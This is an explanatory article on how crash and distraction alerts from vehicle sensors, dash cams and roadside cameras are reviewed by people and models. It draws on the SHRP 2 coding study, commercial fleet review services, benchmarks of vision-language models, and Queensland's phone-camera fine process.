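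The swerve rule is more complicated because a car can turn quickly on an ordinary bend. It uses how quickly the car's rate of turning changes, measured in degrees per second per second. When a driver jerks the wheel and then straightens it, this figure peaks in one direction and then in the other. The software flagged the moment if both peaks passed 15 within two seconds and the car was going faster than about 11 mph.

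Lowering a threshold catches more crashes but also flags many more harmless moments, because drivers make far more moderate stops than violent ones. The institute tried to limit these false alarms by using a braking threshold of 0.3 g only on freeways, where drivers seldom need to brake for junctions. Reviewers started with the most violent signals so that they would find the worst crashes first.

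Reviewers sorted events using definitions broader than everyday usage. A crash included any contact that transferred measurable energy, and any unplanned departure from the road by even one tyre. A near-crash required a rapid evasive manoeuvre by someone. A third category, the crash-relevant conflict, covered less urgent evasive manoeuvres, which did not go on to full coding. The crashes in the database included 637 low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, and only 271 crashes that were probably serious enough to report to the police.

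### What each trigger produced

Hankey and colleagues give the number of real events for each trigger and the percentage of flagged moments that were real. Dividing the number of real events by that percentage gives an estimate of how many moments the trigger flagged. The ranges below are wide where the percentage is small, because the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers and "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

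| Trigger | Moments flagged (estimate) | Crashes | Near-crashes | Lesser conflicts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 0.65 g | 41,000–43,000 | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% |
| Braking at 0.3 g on a freeway | 50,000–57,000 | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes came on | 99,000–128,000 | 456 | 1,462 | 2,549 | 4% |
| Rapid turn one way, then the other | 3,800–5,400 | 25 | 61 | 48 | 3% |
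| Sideways force of 0.75 g | 13,000–22,000 | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% |
| Acceleration of 0.5 g | 12,000–20,000 | 241 | 41 | 25 | 2% |
| Sudden evasive steering | 32,000–96,000 | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% |
| Traction control came on | 15,000–44,000 | 96 | 22 | 101 | 1% |
| Stability control came on | 4,000–12,000 | 17 | 6 | 39 | 1% |
| Swerve rule | over 7,700 | 32 | 17 | 28 | under 1% |
| Airbag signal | over 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | under 1% |
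| Driver pressed the incident button | 13,300–14,200 | 2,062 in all three categories | | | 15% |

The rows overlap, since one skid can set off both the braking trigger and the anti-lock brakes. The figures also count triggers rather than separate events, which may be why hard braking alone has 3,950 near-crashes when the whole database had 2,705 at the time. Some confirmed near-crashes may also not have been fully coded yet.

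Even the best trigger was wrong almost four times out of five. Drivers' button presses were nearly as accurate, although some came from drivers introducing themselves to the camera, as the researchers had asked them to. Of more than a hundred airbag signals, only one came from a real event.

The hard-braking trigger alone could have found at most about 626 of the 1,549 crashes, or 40%. Using only that trigger would have given reviewers about 42,000 moments to check, whereas they actually checked parts of about 370,000 trips. The steering trigger would be one of the first to drop to save time, because its precision was about 1%, but it flagged 384 crashes. Many of the crashes that hard braking misses must be minor, because a car that clips a kerb may not slow down much. Hard braking alone would have missed a smaller share of near-crashes, since drivers usually avoid a crash by braking.

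A trigger's precision is therefore a poor guide to its value to a fleet, because it doesn't measure how many real events the fleet would miss without the trigger.

### What the triggers missed

The institute also found crashes in several other ways. Participants reported some, staff at the collection sites noticed fresh damage on cars, and analysts came across others while watching the video for another reason. Some near-crashes leave almost no trace in the sensor data. Hankey and colleagues give the example of another car almost hitting the side of the participant's. If the participant doesn't react, the data show a car travelling normally, and only the participant's press of the button marks the near-crash.

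They expected most of the undetected crashes to be minor, because reviewers had started with the strongest signals. They were less confident about near-crashes. A bad crash often produces a strong signal, but a narrow escape can involve little braking or steering. A driver who never sees the danger may therefore get a cleaner record than one who brakes for it.

McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, report nearly 7,000 fully annotated near-crashes from the same recordings, up from 2,705 in 2016, while the number of crashes remained at just over 1,500. The 2016 set therefore held at most about two fifths of the near-crashes now annotated. Reviewers may already have confirmed some of the rest by 2016, so the increase does not show exactly how many the triggers had missed.

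### Why the institute also coded ordinary driving

Reviewers described each crash and near-crash with 75 variables, including the weather, the driver's actions, any passengers and who was at fault. They also described 32,586 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving with 37 of those variables.

Without it, nobody could tell which behaviours were dangerous. Drivers check their mirrors all the time, so they'll often have checked them just before a crash. Someone who watched only crashes might conclude that looking in the mirror causes them. The ordinary samples show how common a behaviour is when nothing goes wrong, and researchers can compare the two with an odds ratio:

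odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is the share of crashes that involve the behaviour, and *q* is the share of ordinary driving samples that do. As a made-up example, suppose that drivers hold a phone in 12% of crashes and 4% of ordinary samples. The odds ratio is (0.12/0.88)/(0.04/0.96), or about 3.3, which suggests that holding a phone matters. If drivers checked their mirrors in 30% of both, the ratio would be 1. A fleet that reviews only flagged clips has *p* but not *q*, so it can easily blame crashes on a habit that all its drivers share.

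The institute chose a random sample of ordinary driving moments to compare with the crashes. It had also considered matching each crash with moments from similar conditions, such as the same weather and time of day. Matching is less prone to bias for isolating one risk, but it cannot show how common a behaviour is overall. The random sample includes at least one moment from every driver, and more from those who spent more time driving above 5 mph. Of the total, 20,000 moments follow this allocation exactly, and the other 12,586 are extras for researchers who need a larger sample.

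The random samples could not have turned up many missed crashes, because known crashes occurred only about once every 3,600 trips and each sample covered a short moment of one trip.

### How the institute kept its coders consistent

More than 100 people worked on the triggers and the coding. Most were students working part-time, and all needed a driving licence. New coders could work at most four hours a day, and some were allowed six after several months of accurate work. Everyone took a ten-minute break after each hour and kept phones and bags away from the desks.

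Training took about five days for ordinary driving and ten for crashes, even for people who had coded video before. Trainees studied the definitions, worked through about 40 events with the answers supplied, and then coded new ones while a senior colleague checked everything. They had to answer 90% of the questions correctly in a test of 10 crashes and near-crashes or 20 ordinary moments. Those who failed trained further and took a different test, and the institute removed those who did not improve from the project.

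After that, experienced coders checked the finished work. They reviewed every crash and near-crash, so at least two people saw each one. For ordinary driving, they reviewed all of a coder's work at first, then 50% if the coder made few mistakes, and sometimes 25% for the best coders. If a coder's errors increased, they checked more. This was a sensible use of the reviewers' time, because it put most of the checking where mistakes were likely or would matter most. But the reviewers saw the first coder's answers, which probably made them more likely to accept a doubtful one than if they had coded the clip separately.

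Many of the decisions needed a written rule. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015) defines the start of a driver's reaction as the first look of alarm or the first movement that shows awareness. An earlier revision merged talking or singing alone with talking on a hands-free phone, and left the separate phone category for future studies with the resources to code it properly. A company that wants to penalise hands-free calls would have the same difficulty telling them apart from talking or singing alone on silent video.

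In the tests, a coder took three and a half to four hours to code either seven crashes or near-crashes, at about half an hour each, or twenty ordinary moments, at about 11 minutes each. At that speed, one round of coding would take 2,100 to 2,400 hours for the crashes and near-crashes and 5,700 to 6,500 hours for the ordinary driving, not counting spot checks. The total is about a quarter of the hours that staff spent confirming who was driving.

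### How often the coders agreed

The institute tested its coders six times, at intervals of about two months. It compared their answers with a set that senior staff had agreed on, and repeated some clips from one test to the next to see whether each coder would give the same answers again. Hankey and colleagues report these averages:

| Comparison | Crashes and near-crashes | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
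| Coder's answers against the agreed answers | 88% | 92% |
| Coder's answers against the same coder's earlier ones | 91% | 97% |

The coders' average agreement with the senior staff ranged from 85% to 92% on crashes and near-crashes across the six tests, and was always 92% or 93% on ordinary driving. The coders became more consistent with practice. When they coded the same crash or near-crash again, they gave the same answers 85% of the time in the first comparison and 93% in the last. Four people who took only one of these repeat tests scored between 73% and 94%.

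These are good results for such detailed work, but matching 88% of 75 variables means that about nine answers per event differ from the agreed ones. Simple agreement can also overstate the coders' skill. Hardly any cars roll over, so someone who wrote "no rollover" every time without watching would nearly always be right.

Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. In crashes and near-crashes, only 63% of coders' answers on traffic density matched those of the senior staff, although 92% were within one step on the scale. Agreement was between 70% and 80% on the main entry for driver behaviour, which covers things like speeding and aggressive driving and which an employer would probably care about more than almost any other. If trained people with four camera views disagree with their seniors on at least a fifth of such answers, one reviewer's judgement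 is weak evidence for penalising a driver.

Judging how dangerous a near-crash was is harder still, because there is no damage to measure. McClafferty and Walker asked three experienced coders to rate 76 near-crashes on a four-step scale by gut feeling. They then wrote definitions based on relative speed, the time left before a collision and the type of conflict. They deliberately left room for judgement by letting coders raise the rating when the other party was more vulnerable, such as a pedestrian, because a formula based on time alone would treat a lorry's near miss with a cyclist like one with another lorry. Reference sheets and training improved agreement between the coders.

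### Models that code the video

The human coding of SHRP 2 now also provides the correct answers for testing vision-language models. Zeng and colleagues turned it into about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on five-second clips and tested 14 models on them. They asked each question several times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model passed a question only if it always chose correctly.

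The best model passed 35.7% of the questions. When the researchers asked each question only once, the highest score was 46%, because models often chose an option for its position in the list. The best score was 77% for recognising conditions such as weather and light, but only 34% for cause and responsibility and 30% for behaviour and manoeuvres. A dispute about a driver would often depend on the last two kinds of question.

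The scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do the coders' job today. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were given short, low-resolution clips, while the coders had four views and the sensor readings. The researchers also removed questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. They found some distinctions too hard for the models, including whether the car had hit another from behind or been hit from behind. A fleet that used such a model would need to be sure the model could tell these apart before putting a collision on a driver's record.

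*CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that uses 250 crash videos from roadside cameras and 13,000 questions, some about how the crash happened and what caused it. A roadside camera can show what both drivers did, which the cameras in a SHRP 2 car often could not.

Other researchers let models write the labels and have people verify them, as in *RoadSafe365*, a collection of road-incident videos. According to *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fills in the facts about an incident from at most six frames, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a description from eight. Three of the six frames come from fixed points in the video and the others from moments with a lot of movement. A driver's quick glance at a phone could easily fall between the frames, so the person verifying the labels needs to watch the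 video too.

Researchers use models because rating this much data by hand would take too long. For *WorldLens* (2025), ten people in two separate groups rated computer-generated driving videos. Each rating took about two minutes and eight seconds, and the work took over 930 hours in total. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving*, used software to extract 7.31 million encounters between road users from existing recordings. At the *WorldLens* rate, people would need about 260,000 hours to rate each encounter once. Feng and colleagues describe a choice between the cost of human labels and the errors in generated ones.

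### What a check of a sample can establish

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a clear recent example of a human check on a sample. It tested whether 23 self-driving models respond sensibly when the navigation instruction changes. For instance, a model should turn if the new road is within reach, but carry on if it has already passed the junction. The study used fixed rules to judge automatically whether each response was right, in 9,561 test cases.

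Three reviewers with a background in autonomous driving then judged all 23 models on each of 500 random cases, for a total of 11,500 evaluations. They worked independently and could not see the automatic results. After discussion, they disagreed with the rules on about 80 evaluations, or 0.7%.

This is good evidence that the rules usually give the result a knowledgeable person would. The reviewers could not see the automatic results, so they could not simply go along with them. The sample covers only about 5% of the 220,000 evaluations. If the same error rate holds for the rest, around 1,500 are wrong. That is unlikely to matter much for a comparison of 23 models, but if each evaluation were an accusation against a driver, about 1,500 people would be wrongly accused or wrongly cleared.

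The 0.7% error rate is also less precise than it would be if the 11,500 evaluations were independent. They cover only 500 cases, and one confusing junction could make the rules give wrong results for many models at once. In the worst case, the sample gives no more information than 500 independent checks, and the true error rate could be as high as about 2%.

The average error rate can also be low when the rate in an uncommon type of case is high. Only 334 of the 9,561 cases required the model to take a new route immediately, and the best model succeeded in 22% of them. A random sample of 500 cases would include about 17 of these, with about 400 evaluations between them. If all 80 disagreements were among those evaluations, a fifth of the results in the hardest category would be wrong and the average would still be 0.7%. Reviewers can guard against this by taking a separate, larger sample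 from each uncommon category, as the Virginia Tech institute did when it checked every crash but only some of the ordinary driving.

Fleets would have a harder task than Li and colleagues. People can be expected to agree on whether a planned path leads into the correct road, because that is mostly a matter of geometry. But the SHRP 2 coders often differed from their seniors on whether a driver was aggressive, so a check of a model's answers would partly measure the reviewers' own inconsistency. A model that replaced the coders would also repeat the same mistake for every driver, while a hundred people make different ones. A sample of a few hundred clips would probably expose a common mistake, but if the mistake affected only drivers who wear dark glasses or work at night, the reviewers would have to sample those drivers on purpose.

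## Company dash cams: reviewers between the alert and the driver's record

Fleets can often pay the company that sells their cameras to have trained people check their drivers' clips. Samsara offers this as an optional extra called Safety Event Review, in which its own staff look at most alerts before the fleet's manager does. The service's help page includes the reviewers' rubric, the written rules for passing a clip on or dismissing it.

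### From a hard stop to a coaching session

Suppose a van driver brakes hard because a child runs out between parked cars. Under the rubric, a stop is harsh if the van loses at least 16 mph in two seconds or less. That threshold is a little over a third of a g, far below the 0.65 g that the Virginia Tech researchers used to look for crashes. The camera uploads ten seconds of video, and Samsara adds the peak force, a speed graph and a map of the trip.

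A Samsara reviewer should see the clip within 24 hours, and can dismiss it or send it to the fleet's Safety Inbox with a label. One label, "defensive driving", is for drivers who react within two seconds to something unexpected, which describes the van driver well.

The fleet's manager then chooses a label for the event. According to Samsara, "Needs Coaching" puts the event in a queue for a talk with the driver, "Needs Recognition" improves the driver's safety score, and "Dismissed" means that the event was invalid or the driver was not at fault. After watching ten seconds of video, the manager can therefore count the stop in the driver's favour instead of against them, which the Nottingham formula could not do.

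Alerts for crashes, phone use and blocked cameras skip Samsara's reviewers and go straight to the manager, marked as needing review. This makes sense for crashes, since a manager shouldn't have to wait a day to hear of one. The reason for phone use is less clear. A Samsara help page gives the length of a phone clip as two seconds, though the page may be out of date, since it still lists an alert for drivers without face masks. A driver accused of holding a phone gets one check fewer than a driver accused of a harsh turn and, if that length still holds, is judged on a fifth as much video. The manager is supposed to make up for this, but managers buy the service so that they can watch fewer clips.

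### What the rubric settles in advance

Many of the rules tell reviewers which circumstances excuse a driver:

| Event | What counts | When the reviewer should not pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling stop | The vehicle doesn't slow to 0 mph before the junction, or it gets in the way of someone on the crossing | The video lacks two seconds before the stop sign or two seconds after the middle of the junction |
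| Following distance | Less than one second behind the vehicle in front | Another vehicle cut in, or the camera is out of alignment |
| Lane departure | The vehicle sways, and its centre stays over a line for three seconds or more | The driver changed lanes legally, needed a wide turn or was on a narrow road |
| Harsh acceleration | The vehicle gains 16 mph or more in two seconds | The gain was smaller and the reviewer sees no other unsafe behaviour |

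Under the rolling-stop rule, reviewers give the driver the benefit of the doubt when footage is missing. But a driver who creeps through an empty junction at 1 mph gets the same label as one who crosses at 15 mph. Reviewers will find this rule easier to apply consistently than one about "reasonable" stops, but they can't let a harmless case go.

Review doesn't always help the driver. Reviewers can add labels for smoking, eating or driving more than 6 mph over the limit. They can also forward a stop that was too gentle to count as harsh if they notice another fault, so a false alarm about braking could lead to coaching about eating.

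Some labels are also loosely defined. "Unsafe U-turn" can include a legal and safe one, and "unsafe left turn" can include the wide turns that large vehicles have to make. A manager who reads only the label would wrongly think those drivers had driven unsafely.

The rules have also changed. Under an earlier version of the page, from when Samsara offered the service only to fleets of 500 or more vehicles, a driver ran a red light if the vehicle reached the middle of the junction without stopping while the light was visibly red. The current rule applies only if the driver entered the junction after the light turned red. A driver who crossed the line on amber could have received the label under the old rule but not under the new one, so differences between a fleet's older labels and this year's may partly reflect the change in wording.

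### How other companies use reviewers

Lytx has sold human review the longest. Claims Journal (2005) described a centre where trained staff reviewed clips from its DriveCam recorders every day and sent reports to supervisors. HERE (2017) reported that the recorders saved clips of 12 or 20 seconds and that fleets received reviewers' scores the next day. Lytx's *Our Team* says that the company still sends every recorded risky moment to its reviewers in the Driver Safety Program and that this "virtually eliminates" false positives, but it gives no figures to support the claim.

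*Driveri® Vision Based Driver Recognition Safety Platform* (2024), which Lytx's competitor Netradyne submitted to the Massachusetts transport department, says that older recorders typically produce five minutes of video per driver per week. Watching that once takes about 4.3 hours per driver per year. HERE put DriveCam's customers at more than 650,000 drivers in 2017, so if the estimate is right for them, Lytx would have needed nearly 1,900 full-time reviewers, each working 1,500 hours a year. That staff would be large but not impossible, though it would see only a quarter of one per cent of the driving in a five-day week, based on Netradyne's figure of 400 minutes a day.

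CCJ's *Rapid detection* (2019) reported that technology companies were increasingly dropping human review to cut costs and get information to fleets sooner. Motive has dropped it for some events. On one undated page, Motive says that a team of more than 400 people watches every event video. On another undated page, which describes a newer system, it says that cloud software first gives each event a confidence score, that managers receive over 80% of events without human review, and that the team checks the rest within minutes. Customers can also decline human review altogether, but they then lose Motive's detection of life-threatening collisions.

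Netradyne relies on software in the camera and argues that human review comes too late. Cameron (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of False Positives*, points out that reviewers can remove false alerts from the manager's list but cannot take back a false warning the driver has already heard. Drivers who hear enough false warnings stop listening. If the company holds back a warning until someone has checked it, the chance to prevent a crash has passed.

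Cameron works in Netradyne's marketing department, but the argument is sound for warnings in the cab. It doesn't apply to the driver's record, because an hour's delay makes no difference to a weekly score, and a reviewer can remove a false event before it costs a driver a bonus.

Other companies want software to do the reviewers' job. In 2026, LightMetrics announced a generative AI filter that the company says raised precision from 94% to 99.1% in early use. A filter can raise precision by removing false alarms or by discarding every difficult case, including real events, so a buyer would also need to know how many real events it discarded.

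### When a reviewer loses a real crash

Human reviewers can also miss real events that the camera caught. Motive says that its team considers over 100 possible crashes for every real one. This precision of about 1% is similar to that of the weaker SHRP 2 triggers. Accepting so many false alarms is sensible in order to catch nearly every crash, provided that the reviewers recognise the real ones.

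The Information reported that Motive's cameras recorded a string of collisions one August but that customers never received the alerts. A manager wrote "WE HAVE A PROBLEM" to the 400 employees in Pakistan who vet the results. The Information later reported that these reviewers sometimes struggled to identify collisions.

If both the camera and a reviewer must recognise a crash before the fleet is alerted, the system's recall is the camera's recall multiplied by the reviewers'. A camera that catches 99% of severe crashes and reviewers who recognise 95% of those (an assumed figure) would together find 94%. A fleet that buys review to avoid false alarms will therefore miss some additional crashes, and it cannot discover them from the alerts it receives.

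### How reviewers' decisions train the next model

Each decision also labels a clip, and the company can use the label to train its software. Motive says its reviewers note the time of day, the type of road and the weather, and that the labels helped it improve detection of close following in low light and on curves. In 2019, according to CCJ, Verizon Connect had no review service and instead asked customers to rate the software's classifications from 1 to 5. Samsara has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and says it uses managers' dismissals to improve its algorithms.

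Dismissals are hard to use as training labels because a manager can dismiss an event for two reasons. The camera may have wrongly reported a hard stop, or the stop may have been real but justified. A model trained on both kinds as if they were the same would learn to treat some real hard stops as false alarms. Companies can avoid this by asking managers for the reason, as in Samsara's feedback form and Motive's *Dismiss a Safety Event*, provided that busy managers select the right one.

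Companies also have far more clips than people can label. Active learning is a way of choosing the clips whose labels will teach the model most:

1. People label a starting set of clips, and engineers train a model on it.
2. The model scores a large pool of unlabelled clips, for instance with a probability *p* that the driver is holding a phone.
3. Software ranks the clips by how informative a label would be.
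4. People label the clips at the top of the ranking.
5. Engineers retrain the model with the new labels, test it on separate clips, and go back to step 2 until more labels bring little improvement.

A common measure for step 3 is entropy, which is highest when the model is least sure:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A clip with a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1. The entropy falls to 0.47 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.08 at 0.99, so reviewers would see the first clip long before the last. Ranking by entropy alone can fill the list with hundreds of nearly identical clips from one dark cab, so many systems also select for variety.

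In an early large test at the chip maker NVIDIA, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues tried to improve how well a self-driving system recognised pedestrians and bicycles at night (*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, 2020). Software chose about 19,000 frames for labelling from a pool of about two million, picking those on which several versions of the model disagreed. Experts picked the same number by hand. The software's frames improved detection three times as much as the experts' frames for pedestrians and 4.4 times as much for bicycles.

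*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to models that plan a car's path directly from its sensors. With 30% of the training data from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, the model performed nearly as well as with all of it. The whole collection is only about five and a half hours long, so the share needed from a fleet's archive could be quite different. Both tests used tasks with fairly clear answers. If reviewers disagree about whether a driver was careless, the clips with the most uncertain predictions may also have the least reliable labels.

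### Why the model may never learn from what it misses

In the earlier phone example, the software flagged 1,094 of 100,000 clips. Of the flagged clips, 95 showed a phone, and the software missed 5 other clips that also did. If people label only the flagged clips, the next model gets 999 examples of things that look like phones but aren't. It may learn to avoid half of those mistakes, which would raise its precision from 9% to 16%, and managers would notice the improvement. But if the five missed drivers all held their phones low in their laps, the model would still have no example of a phone held that way.

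Active learning helps only if the model's predictions for those clips are uncertain. If it gives each clip a 1% chance of showing a phone, each has an entropy of 0.08 bits and stays near the bottom of the list. Motive retrains its models on reviewed low-confidence events, which should help with clips the software classifies with low confidence but not with those it gets wrong with high confidence.

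Random checks of cleared clips would eventually find the missing examples, but at half a minute per clip they would take about 165 hours for each phone found. It takes less time to look where there is other evidence of a miss, such as an insurance claim, a damaged bumper or a driver pressing the record button.

Motive says it detects 99% of severe collisions, based on an analysis of missed collisions that its support staff later flagged or whose video customers retrieved themselves. This is a reasonable check for rollovers, which people are unlikely to overlook. It would work badly for a scraped mirror and hardly at all for phone use, since a driver whose call goes undetected has no reason to ask for the video.

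### Whether coaching makes driving safer

The best evidence comes from a study with a control group by Bell, Taylor and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (2017) followed 315 vehicles from two companies for about two years. In one period, drivers saw only a warning light in the cab after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, supervisors also watched video clips with the drivers and coached them.

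With coaching, the odds of risky driving fell 48% further than in the control group (95% confidence interval 18% to 67%) and 39% further than with lights alone. The effect of lights alone was too small to distinguish from no effect.

This result is some evidence against the view that the warning in the cab produces most of the effect. It doesn't refute Cameron, because the lights were much cruder than a modern camera that warns the driver to keep a greater distance, but it suggests that fleets should not expect alerts to replace the conversation.

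An earlier study by Hickman and Hanowski of the Virginia Tech institute, *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations* (2011), tested DriveCam at two haulage companies. The cameras recorded for four weeks without feedback, then for 13 weeks with coaching. Safety-related events per 10,000 miles fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study had no control group, so changes in season or routes could explain some of the fall.

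Both studies support showing drivers their own mistakes on video, but neither compared coaching based on reviewed clips with coaching based on unreviewed ones. They therefore do not show how much of the benefit depends on someone removing the false alarms first.

Companies report larger effects, but from weaker study designs. CCJ reports that collisions fell by 94% between 2010 and 2018 at National Grid, an energy company that used Lytx. According to Entrepreneur, Amazon told Insider that accidents had fallen by 48% and distracted driving by 75% since it put cameras in more than half of its American delivery fleet. Other things will have changed at National Grid in eight years, and Amazon's statement included no comparison with similar vans without cameras. Amazon's distraction figure is also harder to trust because the cameras meant to reduce distraction are used to measure it. Entrepreneur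 also reported that some drivers had started covering their cameras.

### Amazon drivers who could not see the evidence

Amazon's vans use Netradyne cameras, and most of the drivers work for small contractors that Amazon calls delivery service partners. In 2021 Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, interviewed six drivers in five states and the owner of one of these contractors. According to the extract on Slashdot, a technology news site, they said the cameras penalised drivers for looking at a side mirror, adjusting the radio or being cut off by another car. Under Samsara's rubric, a reviewer should have thrown out the alerts for being cut off.

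Seven people are too few to show how often this happens across a fleet of that size, and drivers with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their accounts are more useful for showing what happens after a false alert. The events affected a weekly score, and one driver said his company had emailed Amazon for the images but got no reply (copy in the AI Incident Database). Threatpost reported that a contractor could request the video from Amazon but an individual driver could not. Fortune (2023) described an Amazon driver who had explained the cameras online. One viewer commented that they themselves would fail without knowing what they had done wrong, and the driver answered that "this happens a lot actually".

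Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* reports Amazon's reply that contractors could appeal an event and have it removed from their scorecard. The article notes that appeals take the contractor's time and that the scorecard affects its pay. A contractor therefore has more reason to appeal an event that costs it money than one that harms only the driver. Amazon also told Insider that it had trained every contractor to use the cameras, but the owner Motherboard interviewed said he had received no training. Netradyne did not respond to Threatpost or the Washington Examiner.

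Netradyne has since added a feature that lets drivers dispute an alert in its app. According to the company's announcement, published by Work Truck, the safety manager receives the dispute and can discuss it with the driver. This solves part of the problem, but the manager still makes the decision, and the courts determine whether a driver can challenge a dismissal that follows.

Verizon Connect's advice would move the conversation with the driver earlier. The company tells fleets to check all safety data with the driver, in case the driver braked or swerved to prevent an accident, and not to use its score to compare drivers. Asking the driver first takes a few minutes per event and needs no outside reviewer, but it works only where the employer has time to ask and the driver can trust that an honest answer won't be held against them.

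### Who else sees the footage

Human review means that strangers watch drivers at work, sometimes in a cab where the drivers also eat and rest. In 2023 many clips from Amazon's vans appeared on Reddit. Vice's *Amazon Told Drivers Not to Worry About In-Van Surveillance Cameras* describes some of them, including one filmed with a phone from a monitor on a desk. Privacy International's *Amazon in-van video clips leak to Reddit* concludes that the clips came from inside the delivery contractors, though nobody knew who had posted them. A driver quoted in Slashdot's *Footage From Amazon's In-Van Surveillance Cameras Is Leaking Online* said that Amazon, Netradyne and the contractors had access to the videos but the drivers did not. The leak does not implicate paid reviewers, but each additional person with access could leak footage.

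Companies also keep footage to train their models. Samsara told IEEE Spectrum that it had trained a drowsiness detector on more than 180 billion minutes of video from customers' vehicles, covering 220 billion miles. Those figures give an average speed of 73 mph, which is implausible for a mixed fleet, so at least one of them is probably wrong. Even a small fraction of that much video would include many drivers who never had an alert.

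Much less is known about the reviewers, and there is little independent evidence on their pay, targets or error rates. One Motive job advertisement describes rotating shifts that can run from 11 pm to 7 am, with extra pay for nights, and another requires five days a week in the office. The Virginia Tech institute, by comparison, limited new coders to four hours a day. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that rates employers, argues that without binding rules the market for data work favours speed, scale and low cost over workers' conditions, but its report assesses Sama, a data-labelling company, not a dash-cam supplier.

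Some fleets protect drivers' privacy by storing less video. Netradyne offers a mode in which the inward camera still detects distraction and warns the driver but saves no video. This prevents clips from being leaked, but it also leaves a driver wrongly marked as distracted with no footage to prove the mistake. Even with recording on, the standard device keeps only the last 100 hours of driving, about three working weeks at 400 minutes a day. A driver who wants to show what happened before or after the uploaded clip has to learn of the alert and request the footage within that time.

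## Queensland's phone and seat-belt cameras: a person checks every accusation

In the Australian state of Queensland, roadside cameras look for drivers who hold a phone or travel without a proper seat belt. At least three people look at a picture before anyone gets a fine. A false accusation here can have worse consequences for a driver than a coaching session. According to CarExpert, a motoring website, a phone offence has carried a fine of A$1,209 and four demerit points since July 2025.

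The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024, from the software's first assessment to the fine. Readers can work out from these counts which cases people see.

### From the photograph to the fine

Acusensus, which supplies the cameras, won a A$27.4 million contract extension in December 2024, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. In 2024 the state used nine portable devices and covered twelve lanes with fixed cameras. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), which the consultancy IIS wrote, describes how a case moves through the system.

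Radar triggers the camera, which takes several pictures of every passing vehicle, including its number plate and front seats. Software inside the camera looks for a phone in use or a seat belt that is not worn or is worn incorrectly. If it finds nothing, the system drops the pictures and generally deletes them within a short time. If it finds a possible offence, it crops the picture so that nobody can identify the vehicle and sends it to the supplier, where a reviewer discards it or passes it to the state.

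At first, one officer in the transport department judged each picture and another checked that decision. The Queensland Revenue Office has since taken over the work and also assigns two people to every case. The fine goes to the vehicle's registered operator, who can view the pictures online, name another driver, show a medical exemption from the seat-belt rules, ask for a review or go to court.

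| Stage in 2024 | Cases | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses a picture | 208.4 million | |
| Supplier's reviewer looks at it | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Revenue Office reviews it | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| State issues a fine | 114,000 | 83% |

The state therefore issued one fine for about every 1,800 assessments. There were fewer than 208.4 million vehicles, because the software can assess one picture twice, for a phone and for a seat belt.

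### What it costs to check every accusation

The auditors did not publish the reviewers' hours, so this is a rough estimate. If each picture takes ten seconds, the supplier's 2.7 million reviews take 7,500 hours, or five full-time reviewers at 1,500 hours each. If two Revenue Office reviewers each spend a minute on every one of the 137,000 cases they receive, that adds about 4,600 hours, or three more people. Eight reviewers could then check every accusation, while looking once at all 208.4 million assessments, at ten seconds each, would take about 386.

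At an assumed A$50 an hour, the eight would cost about A$600,000 a year, roughly the revenue from 500 phone fines at the current rate. The state can easily afford to have people check each fine, but a haulage firm that pays for reviews of its drivers' clips collects no fines to cover the cost.

Queensland's Information Commissioner told IIS that a person should take part in such decisions, and noted that the law requires it for these cameras. The commissioner pointed to Robodebt, a failed federal scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits.

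According to the Queensland Audit Office, the high number of reviews at the supplier lets people check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. On the estimate above, the supplier would save two or three salaries if it raised the threshold enough to halve the number of pictures its reviewers check. Some of the pictures they no longer checked would show real offences, and nobody can tell how many from the published counts.

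### Why 4% is not the software's precision

Only about 4% of the pictures that the supplier reviewed led to a fine. This figure can be higher or lower than the software's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real.

The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, so some may not have been for real offences. But reviewers also discard real offences, because a picture may be too blurred to serve as evidence, or may show a dark object that is probably a phone but could be a wallet. The Revenue Office may also have decided some of December's cases in January, although this should make little difference over a whole year.

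The precision is probably still low. Even if reviewers discarded one real offence for every one that ended in a fine, only about 8% of the pictures they received would show an offence. That is close to the 9% in the earlier phone example, and both are tolerable because people check each case before anyone is penalised.

### How many of the fines are wrong

The Queensland Audit Office does not give a separate figure for withdrawn fines, so the share of wrong fines is unknown. In 2022, IIS found that the accuracy of decisions had not been a primary focus of the programme. It recommended that the department analyse its reviewers' accuracy over time and publish the results.

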